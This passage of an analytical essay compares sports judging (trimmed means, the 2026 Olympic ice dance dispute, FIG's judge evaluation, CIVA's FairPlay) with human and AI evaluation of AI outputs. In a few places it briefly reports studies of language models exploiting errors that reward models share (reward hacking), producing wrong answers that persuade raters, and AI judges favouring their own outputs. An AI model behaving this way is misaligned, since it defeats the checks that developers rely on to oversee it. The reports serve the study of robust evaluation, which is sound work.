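Blinding is much easier with text, as in the former journal editors' comparison of peer reviews. But even with the names removed, a rater who uses a model every day may recognize its style, and an AI judge may recognize its own. Evaluators could ask raters to guess the source after marking. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

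### Conformity and independent marking

Judges who can see their colleagues' marks may shift their own marks toward them. In a 2006 experiment by Filip Boen and colleagues, rope skipping judges who saw one another's marks after each performance gave more similar marks than judges who did not. Closer agreement makes a panel look more reliable, but if judges are copying one another, each additional mark adds less information.

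Pressure to agree can also come from the rules. Braeunig cites Jungmin Lee's finding that skating judges moved closer to their colleagues after giving an extreme mark, perhaps to protect their careers. Reviews that punish unusual marks could add to this pressure and discourage a judge who has noticed something the others missed.

Some evidence from freeski halfpipe suggests that a warning does not always make judges conform. Since the 2019–20 season, software has alerted the head judge when the marks for a run are very far apart. Krumer and colleagues report that marks for the same run differ by 2.40 points on average, on a 100-point scale, and that this spread did not shrink after the alerts began. The software responds only to extreme gaps, so ordinary disagreement may never have triggered it.

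There are good reasons for judges to mark independently, but weaker evidence of how much it improves accuracy. The rope skipping experiment tested whether judges agree more when they can see each other's marks, not whether hiding the marks makes them more accurate. Discussion can also correct mistakes, for instance when one judge saw a foot touch the ground and the others missed it. Difficulty judges in gymnastics may confer for this reason, while execution judges work alone.

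An AI developer could do the same by collecting each rater's score before showing them anyone else's. This matters especially when a person works alongside an AI judge. A rater who sees the AI judge's score first may defer to it, and the developer would then count their agreement as evidence that the AI judge was right. Recording the rater's first score and any later revision would show how much their opinion changed.

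### Difficulty, length and confidence

Judges may give a hard routine extra credit for execution, even when the rules tell them to ignore difficulty. Hillary Morgan and Kurt Rotthoff reported this bias in gymnastics in 2014. An athlete who attempts a harder routine then gets a higher difficulty score and also a higher execution score from impressed judges.

Skating data show such a pattern less clearly. In 15,159 performances under the points system, Zitzewitz found almost no correlation between a program's base value and its grades of execution. Judges may have ignored difficulty, or opposing effects may have canceled out. Better skaters, who should earn higher grades, attempt harder programs, but harder elements also cause more mistakes, which should lower grades. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing equally well executed elements of different difficulty.

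Giving judges a list of the planned elements reduces the work of identifying them, but Braeunig mentions that it may also lead judges to expect more from an athlete with a hard program. Separate panels for difficulty and execution, as in gymnastics, do not solve this problem, since an execution judge can still see that the gymnast is attempting something hard.

Length and confidence can make a written answer seem ambitious in a similar way. OpenAI's early models had already learned to write up to the length limit because raters preferred long summaries. Zheng and colleagues tested AI judges by lengthening 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time. The gap suggests that better judges can mostly resist such a crude trick, but the test does not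 show how they would handle more skillful padding.

An assertive tone can also mislead raters. In work first released in 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write in a more or less assertive tone, and raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. This is a serious problem when the rater knows less than the model, because tone is then one of the few things the rater can judge without help.

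Blinding and random order don't help when the misleading feature, such as length, is part of the answer. An evaluator can compare answers of similar length or adjust the scores statistically for length, though the adjustment can go too far because some questions need a long answer. A separate person or program could also check the facts before anyone rates the style, which would be closer to what skating does. There, the technical panel identifies a jump before the judges' grades are converted to points.

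### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that hires its own evaluators has some of the power that national skating federations had over judges. It can encourage favorable reports without asking for them, because if it tends to rehire evaluators who give good news, the others will notice. Zitzewitz's comparison of ski jumping and skating suggests that how judges are chosen for future events can affect how they mark now.

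Better evidence for this comes from outside sport. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully than those the plants chose and paid, and they falsely certified far fewer plants as meeting the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

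The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it does not show how well central selection would work alone. The checking may be the hardest part to copy in AI. A second auditor can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but when a model's work is beyond both evaluators, they may agree only because both found the same confident answer persuasive.

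## What does a panel add, and what does dropping extreme marks do?

A single judge can miss a fault, sit at a bad angle or want a particular athlete to win. A panel of nine helps because its members are unlikely to all make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, some marks are too high and others too low, and averaging cancels much of the error. The typical error of the average is then one judge's typical error divided by the square root of the number of judges, so averaging nine marks cuts it to a third.

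Even a third of one judge's typical error can be large. Liu and Shen estimate that judges' totals for the same free dance at the 2026 Olympics had a standard deviation of 3.62 points. An average of nine such totals has a typical error of about 1.2 points, even if every judge is honest. The French couple won that free dance by less than this, 0.97 points.

### Three ways to combine nine marks

The mean is the sum of the marks divided by the number of marks. The median is the middle mark when they are put in order. The trimmed mean is a compromise between the two that drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest.

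Suppose eight judges give a performance 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and so on up to 8.7, and a ninth thinks it deserves 8.35. If the ninth judge gives that mark, all three methods produce a score of 8.35. The table shows what happens if the ninth judge inflates the mark.

| Ninth judge's mark | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.35 | 8.350 | 8.350 | 8.350 |
| 8.55 | 8.372 | 8.379 | 8.400 |
| 9.50 | 8.478 | 8.400 | 8.400 |

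An inflated 9.5 raises the mean by 0.13 but the trimmed mean by only 0.05. The trimmed mean still rises because the 9.5 is dropped as the highest mark in place of the 8.7, which now counts.

A subtler judge who gives 8.55 raises the trimmed mean by 0.029 and the plain mean by 0.022. Trimming slightly amplifies the distortion because each remaining mark has a weight of one seventh instead of one ninth. In this example, trimming reduces the ninth judge's influence only if the mark is above 8.8, almost half a point above the judge's honest mark. The median moves more than either mean when the judge gives 8.55, and it moves just as far for 8.55 as for 9.5.

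The median also wastes information when every judge is honest. If their errors are normally distributed, the median of nine marks is only about as precise as the mean of six. Gymnastics and diving average the middle three of seven marks, which is closer to taking the median than skating's method of averaging the middle seven of nine.

### What a group of judges can do

Suppose the judge who would have given 8.7 joins the ninth judge, and both give 9.5. Trimming drops only one of these marks. The trimmed mean rises by 0.16, more than three times as much as when one judge acted alone, so the second judge raises the score by far more than the first.

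The median resists small groups of colluding judges better. Even four of them cannot push it above the highest mark from the other five. But if a fifth joins them in giving 9.5, the median is 9.5 whatever the honest judges give. The alleged bloc in Salt Lake City relied on the same weakness in skating's old 6.0 system.

In his 2006 study of national bias, Zitzewitz concluded that both ski jumping and skating, especially skating, discarded too much of the information in extreme marks. He suggested that this may have contributed to vote trading. A judge whose own mark can hardly change the result has a reason to look for partners. But the later finding that trimming seems to restrain bias in freeski halfpipe suggests that some judges do not exaggerate when their marks would be dropped. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how easily judges can make deals.

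After 2002, the ISU randomly dropped some judges' marks, which was supposed to make such deals less reliable. Only nine of the 14 judges' marks counted, with 2,002 possible combinations, so a judge who had sold a vote could not be sure it would count.

Random dropping does little to reduce ordinary bias, however. If a federation averages nine marks drawn at random from 14, each judge has a 9 in 14 chance of counting and a weight of one ninth when counted. The judge's expected weight is therefore one fourteenth, the same as if all 14 marks counted. Discarding five marks also makes the typical error of the average about 25 percent larger. The ISU eventually abandoned the practice.

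Yang and colleagues' method of randomly dropping rubric criteria looks similar but has a better chance of working. The luck of each draw largely averages out over the thousands of scores a model receives in training, but it can't in an Olympic final, which happens only once.

### One judge in Milan

Fournier Beaudry and Cizeron of France beat Chock and Bates of the United States to the 2026 Olympic ice dance title by 1.43 points, leading by 0.46 in the rhythm dance and 0.97 in the free dance. Attention soon turned to the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, who gave the French couple 137.45 in the free dance and the Americans 129.74, a gap of 7.71 points, according to The Express Tribune's *Winter Olympics judge faces rigging claims after ice dance gold score dispute* (2026). AP reported that Chock and Bates would have won gold without her score.

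Readers can check this against the published marks. The ISU's free dance sheet labels the judges only J1 to J9, but converting the grades in column J1 to points and adding the base values and component marks reproduces both reported totals. On the ISU's rhythm dance sheet, column J5 matches, giving the French couple 93.34 and the Americans about 87.60. Liu and Shen, who linked names to marks through the official panel lists, report the same 5.74-point gap and confirm that the French judge sat on both panels.

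Without her column, eight marks remain for each element and component. Dropping the highest and lowest of these and averaging the other six gives the following margins:

| Marks removed | Rhythm dance | Free dance | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (official result) | France by 0.46 | France by 0.97 | France by 1.43 |
| French judge, free dance only | France by 0.46 | U.S. by 0.09 | France by 0.37 |
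| French judge, both dances | U.S. by 0.44 | U.S. by 0.09 | U.S. by 0.53 |

AP's claim is therefore right only if her marks are removed from both dances. If only her free dance marks are removed, the Americans win the free dance by less than a tenth of a point, but the French couple keep the gold.

Removing one judge is not a neutral test either. The free dance panel included an American judge, whose marks this calculation keeps. Two judges on that panel besides Dabouis also had gaps of about four points, but in the Americans' favor. Removing the judge who most favored the winner of a close contest will often reverse the result, whether or not that judge was biased.

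### Why trimming did not help

The ISU drops extreme marks separately for each element and component, so a judge can have an extreme total without giving many extreme marks. Dabouis gave the two couples 40 marks across both dances. For 39 of them, at least one other judge gave the French a mark as high or higher, or the Americans one as low or lower. The exception was a 9.50 for the Americans' presentation in the free dance, for which every other judge gave a higher mark.

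When two judges tie for the highest mark, dropping one leaves the other in the average. A long series of marks at the favorable end of the normal range can therefore add up to almost eight points, with trimming removing little of that amount. A reviewer who compared the judge's totals for the two couples would have noticed the gap immediately.

Trimming even increased the winning margin. The French couple won by 1.43 points, but a plain average of all nine judges' marks would have given them the title by just under one point. The margin grew partly because trimming discarded unusually low marks that other judges had given them, including the 0 for their twizzles in the free dance.

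A majority vote would not have given a more convincing result. Five of the nine judges had the Americans ahead in the free dance, and five had the French couple ahead in the rhythm dance, so each couple would have won one dance. The Americans' majority in the free dance also depended on a judge who preferred them by only about 0.02 points.

The ISU defended the judging two days after the free dance, according to Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026). AP reported that the ISU called a range of scores on a panel normal, said several mechanisms reduce the effect of such variation, and expressed "full confidence in the scores given." The U.S. federation did not appeal within the 24 hours allowed.

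The ISU is right that honest judges disagree, and one event isn't enough to establish why this judge preferred the French couple. But its appeal to the mechanisms is less convincing, because the main one, trimming the extreme marks, had so little effect here.

### How much bias gets through

Liu and Shen worked out how much of a judge's bias a nine-judge trimmed mean should remove on average. They assume that each judge's mark equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and that one judge adds a premium *a* for a compatriot. Setting the true quality at zero to keep the formula short, the expected trimmed mean is

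E[trimmed mean] = (a − E[highest mark] − E[lowest mark]) / 7

Here E means the average over many repetitions. The nine marks add up to *a* on average, because the honest errors cancel. Subtracting the highest and lowest leaves the sum of the seven that count. A plain mean would rise by a/9, so dividing the formula by a/9 gives the share of the bias that remains after trimming.

For a very small premium, that share is 100 percent. The biased judge's mark has about a 2 in 9 chance of being dropped as the highest or lowest, and a 7 in 9 chance of counting with a weight of one seventh. Its average weight is therefore one ninth, the same as in a plain mean. On average, the chance of being dropped cancels the amplification in the earlier example.

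As the premium grows, the judge's mark is more often the highest, so the surviving share of the premium falls, but slowly. In Liu and Shen's data, about 97 percent survives for a judge with the median premium and 87.5 percent for one at the 95th percentile. For the French judge in Milan, the share is between 86 and 96 percent, depending on the dance and the couple.

Trimming does limit how much one judge can change the result. If the premium is so large that the mark is always dropped, the formula gives an expected rise of about 0.2 times the judges' typical disagreement. With the disagreement that Liu and Shen estimated for Milan, the rise is about 0.6 points in the rhythm dance and 0.7 in the free dance. A judge who also marks down a rival could double the effect, to about 2.7 points over the two dances. That would not matter in most competitions, but it is almost twice the margin in Milan.

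The derivation has only one biased judge, so it understates what two could do together. It also trims judges' totals instead of their separate marks. Liu and Shen found that this did not change the winner of any of the 16 segments at the Games.

### Drawing the panel again

Which judges are drawn also matters. For each event the ISU typically had a pool of 13 judges and drew nine of them for the first segment. The other four automatically judged the second segment, along with five drawn from the first nine. This allows 715 possible panels for the rhythm dance and, for each of them, 126 for the free dance, or 90,090 possible pairs.

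Liu and Shen rescored the event under all of these scoring rules. They first treated the official scores as the couples' true quality and simulated judges who made random errors but had no bias. A different couple won in 32 to 34 percent of the simulations. Luck therefore partly decides close results even when every judge is honest, which supports the ISU's point about normal variation.

They then repeated the redraws with bias included. Judges who had sat on the real panel kept their marks, with a small adjustment for the new panel. For each judge who had not, they estimated a mark from those given by judges from outside the top three couples' countries, then added the favoritism typical of that judge's federation. A different couple now won in 45 to 57 percent of the redraws.

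The 57 percent comes from a version without random errors in the estimated marks. The versions with such errors give about 45 percent, which is the figure to compare with the one third that honest disagreement produces. In the women's event, the champion changed in 20 to 27 percent of redraws, compared with 14 to 19 percent from disagreement alone. In the men's and pairs events, the champion never changed because both winners had led by more than ten points.

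These percentages do not measure the chance that the wrong couple won. Some of the marks are simulated, and a federation's typical bias may not be that of the particular judge it sent. What the exercise shows clearly is how much the seating mattered. With random errors included, the French couple led each dance on the following shares of panels:

| Judges on the panel | Rhythm dance | Free dance |
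|---|---|---|
| French judge only | 64.8% | 85.0% |
| Both French and American judges | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Neither | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| American judge only | 11.6% | 48.7% |

In reality, the French judge sat for both dances and the American judge only for the free dance.

Over ten seasons of championships and Olympics with randomly drawn panels, having a judge from the skater's own country in one or both segments improved the skater's final position by about half to three quarters of a place, in fields averaging 30 starters.

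Liu and Shen recommend keeping the leading skaters' federations off the judging panel or, failing that, seating all of their judges or none. The second option is weaker because opposing biases cancel only if they are equally strong, and the table shows that seating both judges was much better for the French couple than seating neither. Rival judges may also make each other more biased. In the four seasons to 2022, judges gave a compatriot a larger premium in the second segment when more of the rivals who started after that compatriot had their own judges on the panel. Liu and Shen did not find this pattern in the next four seasons.

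An AI developer can easily run a similar test. If 13 raters have compared two models, the developer can repeatedly draw nine of them and count how often the preferred model changes. If it changes in a third of the draws, the developer should not treat the result as settled, even if the average looks precise.

### Nine raters who make the same mistake

All these calculations assume that honest errors are independent, but they often aren't. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. Judges on the same side of the rink have a similar view, and the whole panel knows which skater is the world champion.

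A simple formula describes the loss. If every pair of raters has errors with correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then *n* raters are worth

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Nine raters with a correlation of 0.1 count as five. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more raters hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand raters are worth less than two independent ones.

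The correlation in the formula is between judges' errors, not their marks. Good judges' marks should rise and fall together because some performances are better than others, so shared errors are hard to detect from marks alone. If nine judges all overrate a champion by half a point, their marks agree closely and the panel looks excellent. Measuring the shared error requires an outside standard, such as slow-motion analysis or, for AI, questions with known answers.

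### Panels of AI judges

Panels of AI judges are attractive because a developer can add a member for the cost of running another model. In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues tested a jury of three smaller models from different companies. The jury matched human judgments better than a single large judge did, showed less favoritism toward its own members' model families, and cost less than a seventh as much. Those models are now obsolete, but the idea is the same as in sport, where a panel of officials from several countries is safer than a panel from a single country.

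Later evidence suggests that models from different companies are less independent than judges from different countries. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

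Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because people also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answers. It is more worrying that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Shashwat Goel and colleagues, who studied AI judges' favoritism, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. On the hardest questions, a panel of the best available models may therefore be little better than one of them, even if each is an excellent judge.

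Reward models have the same weakness. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues trained groups of reward models and combined their scores, so that a language model would have to exploit errors in several of them at once to score well. This reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the language model exploited errors that the whole group shared. Groups whose members had been pretrained separately worked better than groups whose members differed only in the last stage of training.

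A developer can also make the checkers on a panel differ by dividing the work among them. Shalev Lifshitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could pick better answers by asking many AI checkers to approve or reject each one on a particular aspect, such as the arithmetic or the logic. Models with the same blind spots may still miss the same flaw, but each one at least checks something specific instead of giving an overall impression.

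The rule for combining verdicts should depend on the purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a point as wrongly awarded only when all three of their checking models rejected it. Requiring unanimity is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it would be a poor way to look for dangerous errors, since one mistaken approval would clear a bad answer.

### Raters who want to change the model

Human feedback is also open to manipulation. A rater who only chooses between two answers cannot give an extreme mark, which limits the influence of each judgment. But a rater who gives many judgments can misreport them systematically, and a standard reward model pools them with everyone else's.

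In 2025, Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with existing RLHF methods, even one rater who strategically misreports their preferences could move the trained model arbitrarily far from what would best serve the whole group. They proposed estimating each rater's preferences separately and combining the estimates with a median. With enough raters and data, this leaves raters little to gain from lying.

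They also proved that any method that fully removes the incentive to lie must, in the worst case, perform worse than the best possible model by a factor equal to the number of raters. Most developers will not face anything like this extreme case. But a federation faces the same kind of trade-off when it discards marks, because a rule that ignores unusual opinions also ignores honest ones.

Unusual opinions may reflect a legitimate difference in taste. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of a set of AI answers. AI judges and reward models matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about an answer. A panel of AI judges may therefore agree about an answer that would divide a panel of people, and a developer who looks only at the average would miss that division.

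### When one rater sees the flaw

The judge who gave the French couple's twizzles a 0 may have been careless or too strict, or may have seen something the others missed. If the whole panel had given a 0, the couple would have lost the 1.97 points that the grades added to the element, which is more than the margin by which they won the title. The sheet doesn't include judges' reasons, and trimming discards the mark either way.

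This matters more when checking AI work, where many flaws are matters of fact. Suppose a long proof contains an error that each rater has a 10 percent chance of noticing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of nine raters notices it is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 percent. But a trimmed mean drops the lowest mark, so the warning directly affects the score only if at least two raters notice the error. The chance of that is about 23 percent, and the chance that a majority notices it is less than one in a thousand.

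Giving every rater a veto would cause the opposite problem. If each rater wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound proofs, a panel of nine would reject about 37 percent of them.

A better procedure is to recheck an answer when one rater scores it far below the others. The developer can ask that rater to identify the faulty step, then have other raters check the step without seeing the original scores. Someone who would never have found an error in a 50-page proof may still confirm it once a colleague points to the line. The developer has to record reasons as well as scores, but this takes extra time only for answers on which raters disagree.

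The same procedure makes less sense for taste. If eight raters admire a poem and one finds it dull, the eight have not overlooked a fact, so an average or a median is a fair summary of all nine views. Many AI outputs involve both kinds of judgment. A developer could average the raters' marks for style and still investigate every serious allegation of a factual error, even if only one rater makes it.

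If the other raters cannot tell whether the objection is correct, a second look will not settle it, and the developer needs evidence that does not depend on the panel, such as an experiment, a formal proof or a later outcome.

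## How can judges be graded when there is no answer key?

Nobody can look up the mark that a gymnast's routine deserved, but FIG still has to decide which judges are good enough for the Olympics. It uses the Judge Evaluation Program (JEP), which it began developing in 2006. Heiniger and Mercier rebuilt the program's statistics, using marks from 21 competitions held between 2013 and 2016. FIG's *General Judges' Rules* (2026) require JEP for evaluating judges during and after competitions.

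### Dividing each error by the usual error

The program first needs a control score, which is the best available estimate of the mark a routine deserved. Ideally this comes from a video review after the competition, but FIG did not have one for every routine, so Heiniger and Mercier took the median of all available marks from the regular judges, other officials and reviewers. A judge's error is the judge's mark minus the control score.

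An error that is ordinary on one routine can be unusually large on another, so the program divides each error by the usual spread of judges' marks at that level of quality. Suppose marks usually have a standard deviation of 0.3 around the control score for a weak routine and 0.1 for an excellent one. An error of 0.3 then scores 1 on the weak routine and 3 on the excellent one.

The real spreads in men's artistic gymnastics, from Heiniger and Mercier's companion paper on national bias, are close to these invented ones:

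| Control score | Usual spread | Scaled error for a mark 0.3 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 8.0 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 9.0 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 9.5 | 0.09 | 3.3 |

Without this adjustment, a judge at an Olympic final would look better than an equally good colleague at a qualifying round, because the finalists' routines are easier to mark accurately. The program then combines a judge's scaled errors as a root mean square:

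Marking score = √(average of the squared scaled errors)

A perfect judge scores 0, and a judge whose errors always equal the usual spread scores 1. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. A judge with scaled errors of 1 on four routines scores 1, but a judge who gets three routines exactly right and has a scaled error of 4 on the last scores 2, although both have an average scaled error of 1.

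Each apparatus has its own table of usual spreads. Judges disagree more about the pommel horse than about the vault, and FIG thought it very unlikely that pommel horse judges were worse. With separate tables, an average judge on either apparatus scores about 1. But the program cannot detect an apparatus on which all the judges are poor, because their disagreement sets the standard.

### Why precise judges face a tighter limit

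The program also flags single marks that look suspicious. A fixed limit would flag careless judges constantly and the most precise ones hardly ever, but a careless judge can be honest and a precise one can cheat. The limit therefore depends on the judge's own record:

Flag the mark if its error exceeds 2 × usual spread × judge's marking score

An error of 0.1 never counts as suspicious. On a routine worth 9.0, where the usual spread is 0.15, the limit is 0.18 for a precise judge with a marking score of 0.6 and 0.45 for an erratic one with a score of 1.5. If both judges mark a gymnast 0.3 too high, the program flags only the precise judge, who rarely makes such an error by accident, so there is more reason to suspect another cause. The erratic judge still has a poor marking score, which FIG can use to keep that judge away from major competitions.

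The formula flags about 5 percent of marks, and most of these are probably honest mistakes. Under FIG's current rules, a technical committee must confirm serious signs of bias with its own expert score before the case goes to the sport's ethics body.

### What the marks revealed

In every gymnastics discipline the researchers examined, judges' errors shrank as performances improved. Acrobatic and aerobic gymnastics have separate judges for artistry, and their errors followed almost the same pattern as those of execution judges, although the researchers had expected them to differ. This suggests that people can apply artistic criteria about as consistently as technical ones, at least after similar training. It does not show that the criteria capture artistry, because judges who share a taste will agree even if that taste is poor.

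In artistic gymnastics, female judges were about 15 percent more accurate than male judges. The two groups judge different events and train differently, which might explain the gap. But there was also a smaller gap in trampoline, where men and women sit on the same panels. Heiniger and Mercier suspect that women's judging draws on a larger pool of former gymnasts.

FIG used to grade judges partly on whether they put the gymnasts in the right order. To test this, the researchers simulated 1,000 average judges scoring the eight finalists in the men's floor exercise at the 2016 Olympics. Some ways of scoring the order gave nearly the same information as the marking score. Others gave good judges low scores for one unlucky error between close rivals and gave erratic judges high scores when they happened to get the medals right. FIG also objected that a judge who is always half a point too generous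 may rank everyone correctly while misapplying the Code of Points, and it stopped using ranking scores.

The most consequential finding was that reference judges in artistic gymnastics, whom FIG had picked by hand, had marking scores that were not significantly different from those of ordinary judges. In the other disciplines, they were also no better or worse. In artistic gymnastics, two reference judges usually sat alongside five execution judges drawn at random. If the two groups' scores differed by enough and the reference judges agreed with each other, the final execution score was the average of the two groups' scores, so two people could have as much influence as the other five together. Heiniger and Mercier recommended keeping the additional judges but removing their extra influence. FIG's minimum panel for an Olympic artistic event now has seven execution judges and no reference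 judges.

One weakness of that comparison is that the control score was the median of marks from a panel with more ordinary judges than reference judges. If the reference judges had noticed faults that most of the others missed, they would have looked less accurate. The data therefore show only that reference judges were no closer to the panel's consensus. Only careful video review could show whether their marks were more accurate, but FIG still had no evidence that they deserved their extra power.

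College gymnastics in the United States has since tried grading judges against a board of only two members. College Gym News' *WCGA Releases SCORE Board Details* (2025) describes a pilot program that gave judges one to five points according to how close their scores came to the board's. If the board's members are no more accurate than the judge and all three err independently, about a third of the average squared gap between judge and board comes from the board's own errors.

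### Correcting the marks instead

Competition aerobatics, in which pilots fly set figures such as loops and rolls, has tried a more direct remedy. Its governing commission, CIVA, runs judges' marks through a program called FairPlay, which changes marks before they count. According to CIVA's *The FairPlay System*, the method has stayed essentially the same since 2005.

FairPlay begins by rescaling each judge's marks for similar figures so that all judges have the same average and the same spread. The formula in the rules from FAI (2016), the world air sports federation, amounts to this:

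New mark = panel average + (old mark − judge's average) × panel spread / judge's spread

Suppose a judge's scores average 7.7 with a spread of 0.8, while the panel's scores average 7.3 with a spread of 1.0. A score of 8.5 from this judge is one spread above the judge's average, so it becomes 8.3, one spread above the panel's average.

FairPlay then calculates the mark it would expect from each judge for each figure. After rescaling, this is usually close to the panel's average for that figure. If a judge's actual mark differs from the expected one by less than 1.96 times the typical difference, FairPlay keeps it. If it differs by more than 2.43 times, FairPlay replaces it with the expected mark, and between those limits it blends the two. CIVA introduced the blending in 2018 because pilots disliked their positions shifting each time a new flight entered the calculation. CIVA reports that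 blending cut such minor changes by more than half.

A final test applies a lower limit to each judge's total for a pilot. It is designed to catch small amounts of favoritism spread over many figures, the kind that skating's trimming missed in Milan.

In a plain average, judges who use a wider range of marks have more influence on the ranking. CIVA mistakenly argues the opposite in its case for rescaling, saying that inexperienced judges have more influence than experts because they miss faults and give high marks in a narrow range. If a novice gives two pilots 8.5 and 8.4, and an expert gives them 6.0 and 8.0, the second pilot wins because the expert separated them by more. Rescaling gives the novice as much influence as the expert, which is fair if they differ only in marking style but wastes the expert's skill if the wider range comes from seeing more faults.

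FairPlay also grades the judges. It compares each judge's ranking of the pilots with the panel's final ranking, giving more weight to disagreements involving large differences in score. This weighting avoids some of the problems that led FIG to drop ranking scores. CIVA (2026) uses a judge's three-year average on the resulting index as the main criterion in the first stage of selecting judges.

Correcting a judge is slower than correcting a mark, but it rests on better evidence. JEP can use hundreds of marks to rate a judge as poor, so most bad luck averages out, but the competition result stands in the meantime. FairPlay evaluates a single mark by comparing it with a handful of others, and if it wrongly replaces an accurate one, the error hurts a pilot's result that day. AI developers who discover that a rater was unreliable can collect new judgments on the same answers and retrain the model,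 whereas a federation can hardly rerun a past competition.

### Grading the people who rate AI

The simplest check on an AI rater is to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows. Gymnastics licensing exams work the same way. Under FIG's *Specific Rules for Aerobic Gymnastics* (2024), candidates mark ten routines for execution on video, and their deductions are compared with an expert's. The allowed deviation ranges from zero on a nearly perfect routine to 0.6 points on a very poor one, so here too judges must be more precise about better performances.

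Ten or even 25 test questions are too few to measure one rater's accuracy well. If a rater gets 20 of 25 right, the score is 80 percent, with a usual margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so the rater could be excellent or mediocre. With 100 questions the margin is still about 8 points. Raters must also be unable to recognize the test questions, or they will save their effort for those.

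When the questions are hard, the answer key may be wrong, and a developer who uses it to grade raters would then penalize some of them for being right. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse checked chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that specialists wrote for AI models, and estimated that 29 percent of the official answers conflicted with published research. The test's makers later estimated expert disagreement at about 18 percent in a similar set of questions.

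When there is no key, developers usually report how often raters agree. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, hired raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its researchers and raters agreed about 63 percent of the time. Expert raters do not necessarily agree more often. For GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work from 44 occupations, experienced professionals compared models' work with other professionals' work without knowing which was which. Two experts agreed 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time.

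Agreement is hard to interpret because it depends on accuracy in a peculiar way. If two raters each choose the right one of two answers with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two judges choose between two verdicts, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, they agree 68 percent of the time. They agree just as often if each has only a 20 percent chance of being right. The agreement rate alone therefore cannot distinguish judges who are usually right from judges who are usually fooled by the same kind of answer. If their errors are not independent, agreement can be close to 100 percent at any level of accuracy.

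Raters who consult the same AI model would share its mistakes. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of online workers given a summarizing task used a language model to do it. A developer who pays raters bonuses for agreeing with each other may be encouraging them to use one.

### Estimating reliability from the marks alone

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the right answers and the raters' reliability together. Their example used five anesthetists who had classified 45 patients by fitness for surgery. The method begins with a rough guess at each answer, such as the majority's choice. It then estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, and uses those estimates to guess the answers again, giving reliable raters more weight. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

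A reliable person can then outvote a majority. Suppose one rater is right 95 percent of the time and two others 70 percent of the time, and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. If the first rater disagrees with the other two, the odds in the first rater's favor are

(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.70 / 0.30)² ≈ 3.5 to 1

The lone rater is therefore right about 78 percent of the time. A plain majority vote would choose the wrong answer in most of these cases.

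Later researchers also accounted for the difficulty of each question. In a method that Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, a mistake on an easy question counts more against a rater than a mistake on a hard one. JEP does much the same when it divides a judge's error by the usual spread.

These methods still rely on the assumption that most raters do better than chance. With two possible answers and without that assumption, researchers can't tell whether every rater is right 80 percent of the time or wrong 80 percent of the time, because reversing all the estimated answers fits the marks equally well. The assumption is safe when raters judge whether a photograph shows a dog, but doubtful when a model has learned to produce wrong answers that people tend to accept, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

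Developers grade AI judges in similar ways. In 2025, *PaperBench* compared its AI judge's marks with people's marks for attempts to reproduce research papers. In 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three checking models with human experts on each criterion. Both checks are useful, but an AI judge that passes them may have learned the experts' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

### When the lone judge is right

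FIG's *Appendix to the Codes of Points (COP)* (2026) includes an example in which most of the judges are wrong. Four rhythmic gymnastics judges deduct 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 3.0 points for execution, while a supervisor deducts 2.9. The gap between the supervisor's deduction and the panel's result is large enough to trigger a video review. The review confirms the supervisor's deduction, and all four judges' deductions change to 2.9.

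Before the review, the fourth judge seems to be off by 0.9 when measured from the median, and the other three look excellent. After the review, the fourth judge is off by 0.1 and the others by 0.8 or 0.9. A grading program that used the median would have blamed the most accurate judge and praised the other three.

The lone judge could not have triggered this review, because the scoring system automatically blocks a result when two judges on a panel differ by more than 2 points, and here the largest gap was 1. The review depended on the supervisor. If she had deducted 2.7 instead of 2.9, the gap between her deduction and the panel's would have been within the tolerance, and the panel's score would have stood.

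FIG requires supervisors to enter their own scores before they can see the panel's, so a supervisor's agreement with a judge is some evidence that the score is right. Heiniger and Mercier had warned that reviewers who know the original marks, or are friends with the judges, might give biased control scores. They also found that outside panels and supervisors were no more accurate overall than regular judges, though this measure of accuracy again relied on consensus. It therefore makes sense that disagreements go to video review instead of being decided by the supervisor alone.

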